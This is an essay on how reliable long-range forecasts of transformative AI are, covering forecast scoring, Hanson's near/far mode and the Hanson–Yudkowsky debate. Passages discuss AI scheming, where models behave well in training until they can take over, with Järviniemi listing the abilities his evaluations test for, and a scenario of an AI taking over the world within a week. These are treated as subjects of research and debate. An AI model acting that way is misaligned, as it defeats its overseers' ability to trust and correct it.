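# How reliable are long-range forecasts of transformative technology?

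## Long-range forecasts, the singularity and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast is a claim about events ten or more years away. Demographers make such forecasts about population and energy planners about demand for electricity, usually using decades of measurements. People who forecast transformative technology, which would change society about as much as farming or industry did, have much less data. The best-known forecast of this kind concerns the technological singularity, a hypothesised period in which machines more capable than people drive change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Some people have built careers, research institutes and large charitable programmes around that prospect. Others think nobody can know anything useful about it, and much of the disagreement is about forecasting itself rather than machines.

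### Transformative technology and the singularity

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set a demanding standard by defining transformative artificial intelligence (AI) through the comparison with farming and industry. He wrote the definition for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and added some descriptions that would be easier to check, such as AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of a person, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition still imagined too small a change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the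 Black Death or the two world wars.

Lesser changes can still be dramatic. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but had few other uses, while electricity spread into most of daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that even electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did, or lift measures of well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. Predicting that AI will matter as much as electricity is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting another industrial revolution, and the weaker claim could easily be right even if the stronger one is wrong.

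The mechanism behind the singularity hypothesis comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good declined to describe the later stages because ultraintelligent machines would be designing the machines by then, and he saw no way to guess what principles they would use.

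The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made that ignorance central to his idea of the singularity, which he described in *Technological Singularity* (1993) as a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to do this even faster would open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

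The word has since picked up several meanings, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in *The Singularity* (2010). It can loosely mean any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, or strictly a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. In theory, the strict kind could happen if computing speed doubled with every two years of design work and the designers were machines running on the computers they designed. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process short of infinity. Chalmers uses the word for Good's feedback loop, with or without the runaway in speed.

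That moderate version still depends on strong claims. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the critic Thorstad (2024) breaks it into a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will last long enough to cause a break in human history. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would still take twenty years. Most proponents have faster growth than that in mind.

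### Four kinds of claim

People who argue about the singularity often fail to separate claims about whether it is possible, whether and when it will happen, and what it will lead to. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

Vinge argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition. Every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he says, that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a claim about how states and firms behave, so a person could accept everything Good wrote about machines and still reject it.

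Chalmers argues in separate steps that there will be AI of human level, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step in two ways. The first is "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. The second is a loose time frame, in which "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Karnofsky also separates the date from whether transformative AI is possible in principle, and considers the date the thornier question.

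Even people who expect a singularity disagree about its consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones fairly precisely. The second, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do. The third expects Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky observed that these views conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge's view also has weaker forms. In a debate hosted by the economist Robin Hanson and preserved as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor suggested that even if people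 were like ants compared with smarter minds, they might still predict some of what those minds do, as ants do with people.

An example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that superhuman AI is possible, an 80% chance that someone eventually builds it if it is possible, and a 25% chance that it is built within thirty years if it is ever built. The chance of seeing it within thirty years is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 18%. A conclusive proof that such machines are possible would raise this only to 20%, because most of the uncertainty is about timing.

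### Horizon, base rate, inside view and outside view

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning whether it was right. The ten-year threshold for "long-range" is a convention, which Muehlhauser (2019) adopts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run the best-known studies of political forecasting, used "long-term" in his early work for horizons of mostly three to five years.

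A forecaster takes the inside view by reasoning from the particular causes and details of a case, and the outside view by reasoning from how similar cases turned out. LessWrong's *Inside outside view* gives the example of a person with a project due in thirty days. On the inside view, the person plans to finish a fifth of it each day and expects to be done in five days. On the outside view, the person remembers finishing every earlier project just before the deadline and expects to need all thirty. According to Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), decision makers lean strongly towards the inside view because they treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

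The reference class is the set of past cases that an outside view treats as similar, and the base rate is how often the event happens in that class. Both are easy to find in some fields. For example, *The outside view* cites the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's work on large projects, which found that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Anyone assessing a new line therefore has good reason to lower its demand forecast.

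There is no such database for transformative change. Karnofsky counts two transitions on the scale of farming and industry in roughly the past 10,000 years, one of them within about the past 300. Two in 10,000 years gives a 0.02% chance per year, and one in 300 years gives 0.33%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup> as the standard rule for converting a constant yearly chance *f* into a chance over *T* years. Over thirty years, the longer history yields 0.6% and the shorter one about 9.5%. Changing the reference class therefore changes the estimate about sixteenfold, and neither estimate rests on more than two events. Trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past rate of change, avoids counting rare events but needs a reason to think the rate will hold.

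### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, scorers must be able to tell whether it came true, and a stated probability helps greatly. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark that right or wrong without first deciding what "reliable" meant.

For forecasts with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over *n* forecasts:

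$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* and wanted it to give forecasters no reason to misreport what they believed. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. Someone who believes rain has a 70% chance, and states 70%, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Stating 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

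A low Brier score doesn't necessarily show skill. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to every event in a set where 10% of them happen. The one in ten that happens scores 0.81 and the other nine score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.09. That looks far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, yet the forecaster has shown no ability to tell one case from another. Anyone who knew the base rate could have done the same, and the rarer the event, the better the score looks.

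| How often the event happens | Brier score for always stating that frequency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |

Meteorologists therefore separate accuracy from skill. Skill, in the usage of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, is accuracy relative to some reference forecast, such as chance, no change or the long-run average. A common formula is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score. An analyst who scores 0.15 on questions that split evenly has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.25, or 0.4. The forecaster who always says 10% has a better Brier score and a skill of zero. Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time, which was how often it rained. (His scale runs from 0 to 2, so both figures are double what the formula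 above would give.)

The score is least helpful for rare events, and transformative technologies are presumably rare. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099 and one who always says "never" scores 0.0100. A sceptic who dismissed every radical invention could therefore score very well and still miss the one that mattered. The weather scientists make a related point about fog at airports: when missing a rare event has serious consequences, it can make sense to forecast it more often than it occurs, but squared-error scores penalise that heavily.

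Calibration is a separate test, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell on only half the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasts still carried information, since rain was much less common when the stated chance was low, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without providing any information, as in Muehlhauser's example of a person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

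### Why feedback is so scarce

Rain forecasters can find and fix such faults because they see the next day whether it rained. Someone who makes one short-range forecast a week sees more than 500 outcomes in ten years, but someone who makes a thirty-year forecast at 35 learns the result at 65, and perhaps sees only one such result in a career.

A forecaster who gives 90% probabilities to events that happen 70% of the time is seriously overconfident, but one outcome will hardly reveal it, because the event still happens seven times in ten. After ten independent outcomes, the forecaster still has about a 15% chance of nine or more hits, and so of looking well calibrated. After a hundred outcomes, which take about two years to collect at one a week, the chance of ninety or more hits is negligible.

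Asking many long-range questions at once helps somewhat. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters questions about national borders and nuclear weapons, with horizons of up to 25 years, so the last answers came due only in 2022. The forecasters could not correct their methods in the meantime. Answers about the same thirty years are also not fully independent, because one large war or breakthrough could change dozens of them. Tetlock and colleagues consider feedback on accuracy critical for turning expert knowledge into good forecasts, and long horizons remove most of that feedback.

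Researchers who study forecasting face the same delay. Muehlhauser notes that a well-designed experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to produce a result. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's large forecasting study, had horizons of one to six months. The best data on human forecasting therefore come from horizons far shorter than those that matter for transformative technology.

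### The communities that argued over it

For decades the singularity attracted more attention on internet forums and in popular books than in universities. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. He and Hanson both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning that began in 2006. Hanson used the blog to analyze how people talk about the future with construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by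 July 2022, and it also funded Tetlock's research. Tetlock and his associates founded Good Judgment Inc and the Forecasting Research Institute, and coined the word "superforecaster" for a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so.

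## The case that distance distorts thinking: Hanson on near and far mode

People who forecast thirty years ahead get almost no feedback, so the reliability of their forecasts depends heavily on how well people think about distant events without it. Hanson believes people think about such events badly and in predictable ways. He starts from construal-level theory, but his conclusion about futurism goes well beyond that psychological theory.

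### What construal-level theory claims

The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope set out the theory in *The psychology of transcending the here and now* (2008) and *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). People directly experience only themselves, here and now, and must construct everything else mentally. Something can be distant in time, space, social relationship (a stranger is further away than a friend) or likelihood (an unlikely event is further away than a likely one).

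According to the theory, the further away something is in any of these ways, the more abstractly people think about it, and thinking about it abstractly makes it seem further away. Thinking about one of the four distances also brings the others to mind. People who hear that an event happened long ago tend to picture it happening far away and to a stranger, though the date implies neither.

When people think abstractly in this sense, they focus on something's purpose and ignore its circumstances. They think of studying tonight as reading a textbook, but of studying next year as doing well in school. A guest lecture months away appeals to them if the topic is interesting, but one this afternoon needs to be at a convenient time.

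### From psychology to futurism

Liberman and Trope's 2008 review came out on 21 November. Five days later Hanson published a post about it called "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", which Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Thinking*, a collection of Hanson's writing. Hanson sorted the findings into two lists of things that bring each other to mind, and soon called them near and far. LessWrong's wiki adopted both lists as its definition of the terms. In condensed form they look like this:

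| | Near mode | Far mode |
|---|---|---|
| People | me, us, friends with changeable traits | them, strangers with fixed traits |
| Detail | concrete, messy, dependent on context | schematic, few features, tied to goals |
| Events | likely, local, departing from the trend | unlikely, global, following the trend |
| Acts | feasible and safe | desirable and risky |
| Judgements | uncertain | confident and polarised |

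Hanson's crucial step is to argue that these features are not bundled together in the world itself. The people of 2090 will have lunches, colleagues and petty quarrels, and their lives will unfold in particular places. If a picture of 2090 contains only global events and grand causes, the reason may be that the person imagining it is far away. If so, they would have imagined much the same thing whatever 2090 turned out to be like, and the picture is poor evidence about 2090.

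Hanson worked through the consequences in *The Future Seems Shiny* (2010). Because distant things seem to come in few kinds, people imagine a future with few kinds of food, furniture or clothing, and films dress everyone alike. People also imagine a few sharply distinct groups, such as humans and robots, with little variation within each. Since people in far mode see themselves and others as acting on firm principles, they easily picture those groups coordinating well and fighting without compromise. He thinks this makes a war between humans and robots seem natural to expect, even without evidence.

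Far mode also makes people trust their theories too much. They reason by analogy, using broad concepts such as "progress" and "intelligence", and rarely build mathematical models. A theory that describes at best a weak tendency, other things being equal, starts to look like a law with rare exceptions.

A lack of detail can produce this confidence. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The whole plan then has about a 35% chance of success. Someone who pictures it as a single step with a 90% chance will be far too confident, because they don't think of the other ways it could fail.

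Hanson's *Beware Far Values* describes a related problem with ideals. He assumes that people strike roughly the right balance between values and practical constraints in small everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch. They give values much more weight in distant choices, and because Hanson sees no good reason why values should matter more there, he concludes that people give them too much weight. The distortion is worst when everyone shares the value, because nobody favors the opposite. He thinks that futurists who agree that democracy is good, for example, become too confident that pleasant futures will be democratic. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people balance everyday choices well, and one commenter replied that there would be fewer addicts if they did. People also have a fair reason to rely on values when planning far ahead, since they know what they value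 now much better than they know what constraints they will face in fifty years.

Audiences may make this worse. In "We Add Near, Average Far" (2012), also in *Our Thinking*, Hanson suggested that people who pay little attention to a subject judge a case by the average strength of its arguments, so adding a weak argument to a strong one makes the case less persuasive to them. Futurists who repeat one clear idea would then get the most attention, while the most accurate ones probably use hundreds of clues, many of them weak. Hanson guessed this by analogy with Tetlock's results on political experts and had no data on futurists.

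In 2019 Hanson applied the theory to surveys of AI researchers in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Researchers often said that human-level AI would take 40 or 50 years. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the answers were about twice as long. He found this troubling because employers would presumably use machines that could do everything more cheaply, so the dates should be close. He took the gap as typical of far mode, in which people trust simple theories and neglect messy details.

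An inconsistency like this is good evidence that some of the answers are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. Far-mode bias is therefore a reason to be less sure of a date, not to expect a later one. Hanson himself thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, which now looks much too long.

### One claim in two modes

Good's argument about machines that design machines can serve as a test case. In far mode, it might go: "Once machines are more intelligent than people, they will design still more intelligent machines, and progress will explode." This version has one kind of machine, one quantity and one trend. Chalmers's series of doublings in computing speed, each taking half as long as the last, fits it well.

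In near mode, the same claim might read: "In 2035, an AI system at a chip company takes six months to finish a design that would have taken the engineers a year, and a factory then makes the chips." Anyone who pictures this has to ask questions that the far-mode version doesn't raise: how long the factory takes, who tests the chips, whether the company will risk skipping some of the checks, and whether the next design will bring as large an improvement as the last.

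The answers can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose that design takes up only half of the first two-year cycle, and that manufacturing and testing take the other half however fast the designers think. Successive cycles then last 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, gradually approaching 12. Speed rises about a thousandfold in twelve years, which would still be extraordinary, but it never becomes infinite. If faster machines also speed up manufacturing, the original arithmetic is closer to the truth. Thinking in near mode makes clear that the forecast depends on how fast factories can go, though it doesn't settle how fast that is.

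### Hanson's remedy

Hanson doesn't want people to give up abstractions. In *Vet Abstractions* he grants that they make reasoning faster and help people carry lessons from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. But abstractions leave out detail, and how much that matters varies from one case to the next. (He exempts mathematics, where inferences are precise enough that dropping detail causes few problems.)

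Hanson thinks educated people especially trust abstractions too much. New graduates are near their lifetime peak at writing abstract essays, but they overestimate how productive this will make them at work. A few years later they are far more productive, mostly because they have learned details, while their abstractions have hardly changed. He attributes this excess trust to status, which people gain more by using school-taught concepts fluently than by noticing when those concepts fail.

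Academics at least challenge and test the concepts they teach. Hanson enjoys the informal communities where well-educated people talk outside universities, including the "rationalists" around LessWrong. But he thinks that people there introduce new abstractions with less testing, and he calls this "my main criticism, which I've repeated often, of AI risk discussions". He advises collecting known examples and checking which abstract claims hold for them. When two concepts cover the same subject, people can also run the argument with each and compare the results. He offers no general recipe, though elsewhere he has summarized the core of his approach as "Test Near, Apply Far".

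Hanson's interview with AI Impacts includes an example of this. He had read a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as a warning about an "agency problem", the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. He thought Christiano expected the problem to be especially bad with AI because the agent would be very smart. Hanson replied that research on agency problems does not find them to be worse with smarter agents. Christiano answered that he had not been describing an agency problem, which baffled Hanson.

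So testing a concept on known cases helps only if both sides agree on which concept they are testing and the cases cover the relevant range. Research on human agents covers differences in intelligence between people, but not a machine far more intelligent than any person. Someone worried about such a machine could accept everything Hanson said about the research and still be worried.

Hanson's preference for concrete cases also shaped his view of when to prepare. He told AI Impacts that when people anticipate problems usefully, they are usually working with concrete designs. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. That comparison depends on AI being very far off, and it is much weaker for systems that people can already examine.

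### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest early objections came in a LessWrong discussion in January 2010. It began with *Far & Near / Runaway Trolleys / The Proximity Of (Fat) Strangers*, a post by the user botogol (2010) about a talk on the trolley problem. In one version of the problem, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a fat man off a bridge into its path. A fat man was sitting next to botogol, and his presence made the thought experiment feel slightly more real.

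The commenter Psychohistorian objected that botogol had changed what counted as near and far once his own judgement changed. If people can always change the labels afterwards, no observation could count against the theory. Hanson asked whether Psychohistorian would call a concept "worked out in dozens of academic papers" meaningless because it was hard to apply in one context. Psychohistorian answered that a major limitation is not the same as being meaningless, and that Freud's theories had plenty of papers behind them too. He wanted someone to state in advance what near and far thinking would each suggest about a problem, and then look at how people actually thought. Another commenter, SilasBarta, complained that the wiki's definition was only two lists of loosely related terms.

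Hanson's reply was weak, and his own posts are open to the objection. In *The Future Seems Shiny* he writes that people in far mode expect trends to continue with few deviations, but also that they readily believe theories on which long-standing trends will break, such as the idea that natural resources will soon run out. Forecasts that extend a trend and forecasts that break it can therefore both count as far-mode thinking. Psychohistorian's objection damages the casual use of the labels in arguments about the future much more than it damages the psychologists' work, because in an experiment they can set the distance first and measure the thinking afterwards.

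Moving from far mode to near mode can also replace one kind of overconfidence with another. A person who plans a project day by day can be badly overconfident, as people taking the inside view often are. In "Beware the Inside View" (2007), another post in *Our Thinking*, Hanson described doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw and repeatedly feeling sure, after careful checking, that many pieces were missing or came from another puzzle. Only one piece was missing. He corrected himself with the fairly abstract thought that so many missing or extra pieces were unlikely.

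Far mode also has merits. Trope and Liberman connect abstract thought with toolmaking, language, farming and planning for the distant future. Hanson quotes them in *Near-Far Summary* and agrees that far thinking gives people the flexibility, perspective and self-control that civilisation needs, but adds that it makes them "more deluded and hypocritical". Nobody can think about 2090 without abstraction, so his complaint can only be about how much people trust the result.

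One commenter on *Vet Abstractions* pointed out that the post is itself extremely abstract. Hanson had already applied the argument to himself in "Doubting My Far Mind" (2010), where he wrote that he could do a lot of abstract thinking about what is good for the world but did not trust it much. His self-doubt is consistent with his argument, but it does not test the near/far distinction.

### A change of mind from practical work

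In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), Olli Järviniemi described his own move between the modes. He had begun working on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, and had to think about which to run on GPT-5, then unreleased. He now thought he had been overconfident a year earlier, when he expected advanced AI to behave well by default in training and testing until it could take over. Researchers call this behavior scheming or deceptive alignment.

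To design a test, Järviniemi had to list what a model would need in order to scheme. In the textbook version, the model would have to understand that its inputs are prompts written by people, know that it is in training, and have a correct idea of what the training rewards. It would have to do much of this thinking whatever the input, without ever revealing its plans or mistaking a test for real use. Järviniemi granted that a true superintelligence would find all of this easy, and that people could dispute whether every item is necessary. But he argued that knowing only that a superintelligence would be very intelligent does not help anyone design the tests, and that skipping over the particular abilities makes it harder to tell when to expect scheming. A list of abilities is useful because researchers can check each new model against it.

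Thinking concretely also made him expect more from AI in some ways. A prediction market had given AI around a 25% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which he had thought too high. In 2024 a system from Google DeepMind came within a point of gold, and the market jumped to 70%. He concluded that he had been assuming the task needed "Real Intelligence" instead of asking which methods DeepMind would try and how well they would work. He also took the automation of AI safety research more seriously once he could sketch the steps, from feeding a model good papers to having copies of it run experiments.

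This is one person's report of his own thinking, and Järviniemi admits that the new approach would not have told him when the olympiad result was coming. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that near mode always favours sceptics, because the same habit made him both less sure of a catastrophic scenario and more open to rapid progress.

### Two claims that can come apart

Hanson's case combines a claim about evidence with a psychological claim, that distance makes people think more abstractly and more confidently. The psychological claim is in some doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) reported four new tests of the theory in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. The commentary *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* describes the effects as weaker than predicted, absent or reversed.

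Hanson's claim about evidence, that inferences from untested abstractions are unreliable, could be true even if distance had no effect on thinking. Most of his support for it in *Vet Abstractions* comes from graduates, business ideas and political arguments, none of which need be distant in time. If someone forecasts an intelligence explosion by treating intelligence as a single quantity that drives its own growth, it is reasonable to ask where that concept has worked before, whatever psychologists find about construal. Even if construal-level theory were well confirmed, it would not discredit every distant forecast. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from highly abstract laws, and people trust these predictions because the laws have passed many tests on past eclipses.

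## The case for reasoning from causes, and the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because they know what moves the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing causes can also support conclusions about a distant technology, though not about when it will arrive. He and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Both took the singularity seriously, and much of their disagreement was about what anyone can infer about an event that has never happened.

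### Predicting a destination without a date

Spaceflight shows how far a causal argument can reach. In 1903, a few months before the Wright brothers' first flight, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass at launch and $m_1$ is its mass when the fuel runs out. Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres per second, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4. The rocket must therefore start about $e^2$, or 7.4, times as heavy as it finishes, and heavier still to overcome gravity and air resistance. That is difficult but possible, especially for a rocket that drops its empty stages. Statistics on earlier vehicles would have suggested that nothing leaves the atmosphere. Tsiolkovsky could use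 the equation to show that chemical fuels were enough, but not to predict that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

The date was harder to predict because it depended on much more than physics, including two world wars and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters also can't learn from physics whether anyone will want a technology. The United States spent about a billion dollars trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft before it gave up in 1961. The aircraft was physically possible, but its benefits didn't justify the weight of its shielding and the danger of a crash.

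Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about minds in a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which contains their 2008 posts and some later rounds of the dispute. He points out that human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he sees no physical reason why something couldn't do a brain's work a million times faster. If people ever replaced their engineers with minds like that, he says, technological progress ought to speed up. He offers no date or growth rate. His conclusion depends only on the gap in speed and the assumption that the speed of thought is one of the limits on progress.

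### A week to take over the world

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated a scenario they called "foom", in which a single AI improves its own design and goes, within about a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson put the chance that one AI would make such a sudden jump below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends are only weak evidence about the future.

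Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools would improve one another until it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming radically productive. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why anyone should expect more from a small group of AIs.

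Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart bewildering. Engelbart's tools helped people work but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking procedures would change the system doing the improving. Engelbart's failure is therefore strong evidence against foom only for someone who already thinks the two processes are alike, and Yudkowsky and Hanson were soon debating how to judge whether they are.

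### When past cases are a good guide

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view is better for some problems, such as predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002), people who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Previous Christmases are a good guide because the same things cause delays every year.

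Engineers can do without past cases when they understand every part of a problem precisely, as they did when they plotted the path of the first Moon rocket. But Yudkowsky thought that neither past cases nor precise calculation works for something new whose causes differ from those of earlier events. He thought people then have to picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side. He called this the weak inside view.

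Yudkowsky calls a generalisation "surface" if it extends a pattern across a change in whatever produced the pattern. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI, because human engineers had produced the trend and the AI would replace them.

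Yudkowsky (2005) had taken a harder line a few years earlier in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list. He wrote that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. Analogies do not qualify, he argued, and people tend to choose them after deciding on the answer. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such requirement. The standard does seem too strict, since planners can learn from the average error of rail projects even though the projects differ in length, country and politics. But there are many rail projects, and only two or three events that anyone would compare with the arrival of superhuman AI.

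The weak inside view also has a serious problem, which Yudkowsky raised himself. He couldn't think of a historical case in which it had conflicted with a surface extrapolation, so he had no record of how often such causal arguments succeed. He then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if Hanson's series of past growth spurts did not continue. Hanson gave that outcome a probability of a quarter to a half, so he was fairly unsure of his own extrapolation.

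Yudkowsky's best example of an event without precedent was the origin of life. For nine billion years, a bright or long-lived star did nothing to make later stars resemble it. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and the better copiers became more common. Nothing earlier had worked by copying and selection, so an observer could not have foreseen this from past trends and would have had to work out what copying with errors leads to. Yudkowsky admitted that he probably wouldn't have guessed it either, and might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop. The example is good evidence that forecasts based on trends can miss a completely new process, but much weaker evidence that people who reason from causes will predict it.

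### Hammers and hemlock

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the distinction between deep causes and surface features. He argued that every way of thinking about an object leaves out most of its details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's length and the weight of its head matter for how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for hanging it on the wall as decoration. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson thought the relevant concepts came from academic work on innovation and economic growth, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar enough to be informative.

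Yudkowsky asked where such categories come from. Someone might predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died. Someone who knew how hemlock acts where nerves meet muscles could predict his death even if nobody had ever drunk it, and could also make some predictions about a new poison.

Yudkowsky found a small mistake in Hanson's list that supports his case for reasoning from causes. Hanson had written that the cost of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, but shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long would be hard to pack. People see this immediately because they picture the packing, so a causal picture was already guiding their choice of abstraction. This shows that people rely on causal pictures, but everyone has packed a bag and nobody in 2008 had watched an AI redesign itself, so the example doesn't show that people can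 trust a causal picture of something they have never seen.

### Testing ideas on familiar cases

In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that inventing theories is far too easy, so people should test them where they know a lot before applying them where they know little. When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast distant events, he said yes, but told them to settle any doubts by testing the markets on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time. Likewise, he argued, an astronomer who explains the vast empty regions of space with a new kind of matter should ask where people could find or make that matter on Earth.

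Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked for an observer before humans existed, who could use only ideas tested by then. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to anticipate humans. This is a real drawback, since the rule protects people from bad theories partly by making them miss rare, unprecedented events. Whether the protection justifies the drawback depends on how many bad theories there are for each good one, and Hanson assumed there were a great many.

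Yudkowsky made a stronger reply in "Underconstrained Abstractions". Even when a theory fits the familiar cases perfectly, other theories may fit them just as well and give different predictions for an unfamiliar case. Moore's law, for example, could describe how computing power grows with time, what happens when companies invest exponentially more and get diminishing returns, or what human researchers achieve when they think at a certain speed.

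Two explanations of the same trend can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose chips double in speed every two years. A research staff of constant size could produce this record if every doubling took the same amount of work. So could a staff that doubled every two years, if every doubling took twice as much work as the last. Now replace the staff with a fixed number of artificial researchers who run on the newest chips, and so think twice as fast after each doubling. If the work per doubling is constant, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's series, and progress explodes. If the work doubles each time, the researchers' speed only keeps pace with it, and every doubling still takes two years.

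Data on research effort can help decide between these possibilities. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that by 2014, keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Spread over some 21 doublings, that is about 14% more work for each one. If researchers became twice as fast with every doubling, each doubling would still take less time than the last, and the whole series would take about five years. The calculation suggests that diminishing returns of the size seen so far would not be enough to stop this acceleration, but it ignores factories, experiments that take a fixed time and the physical limits of chips, any of which could stop it.

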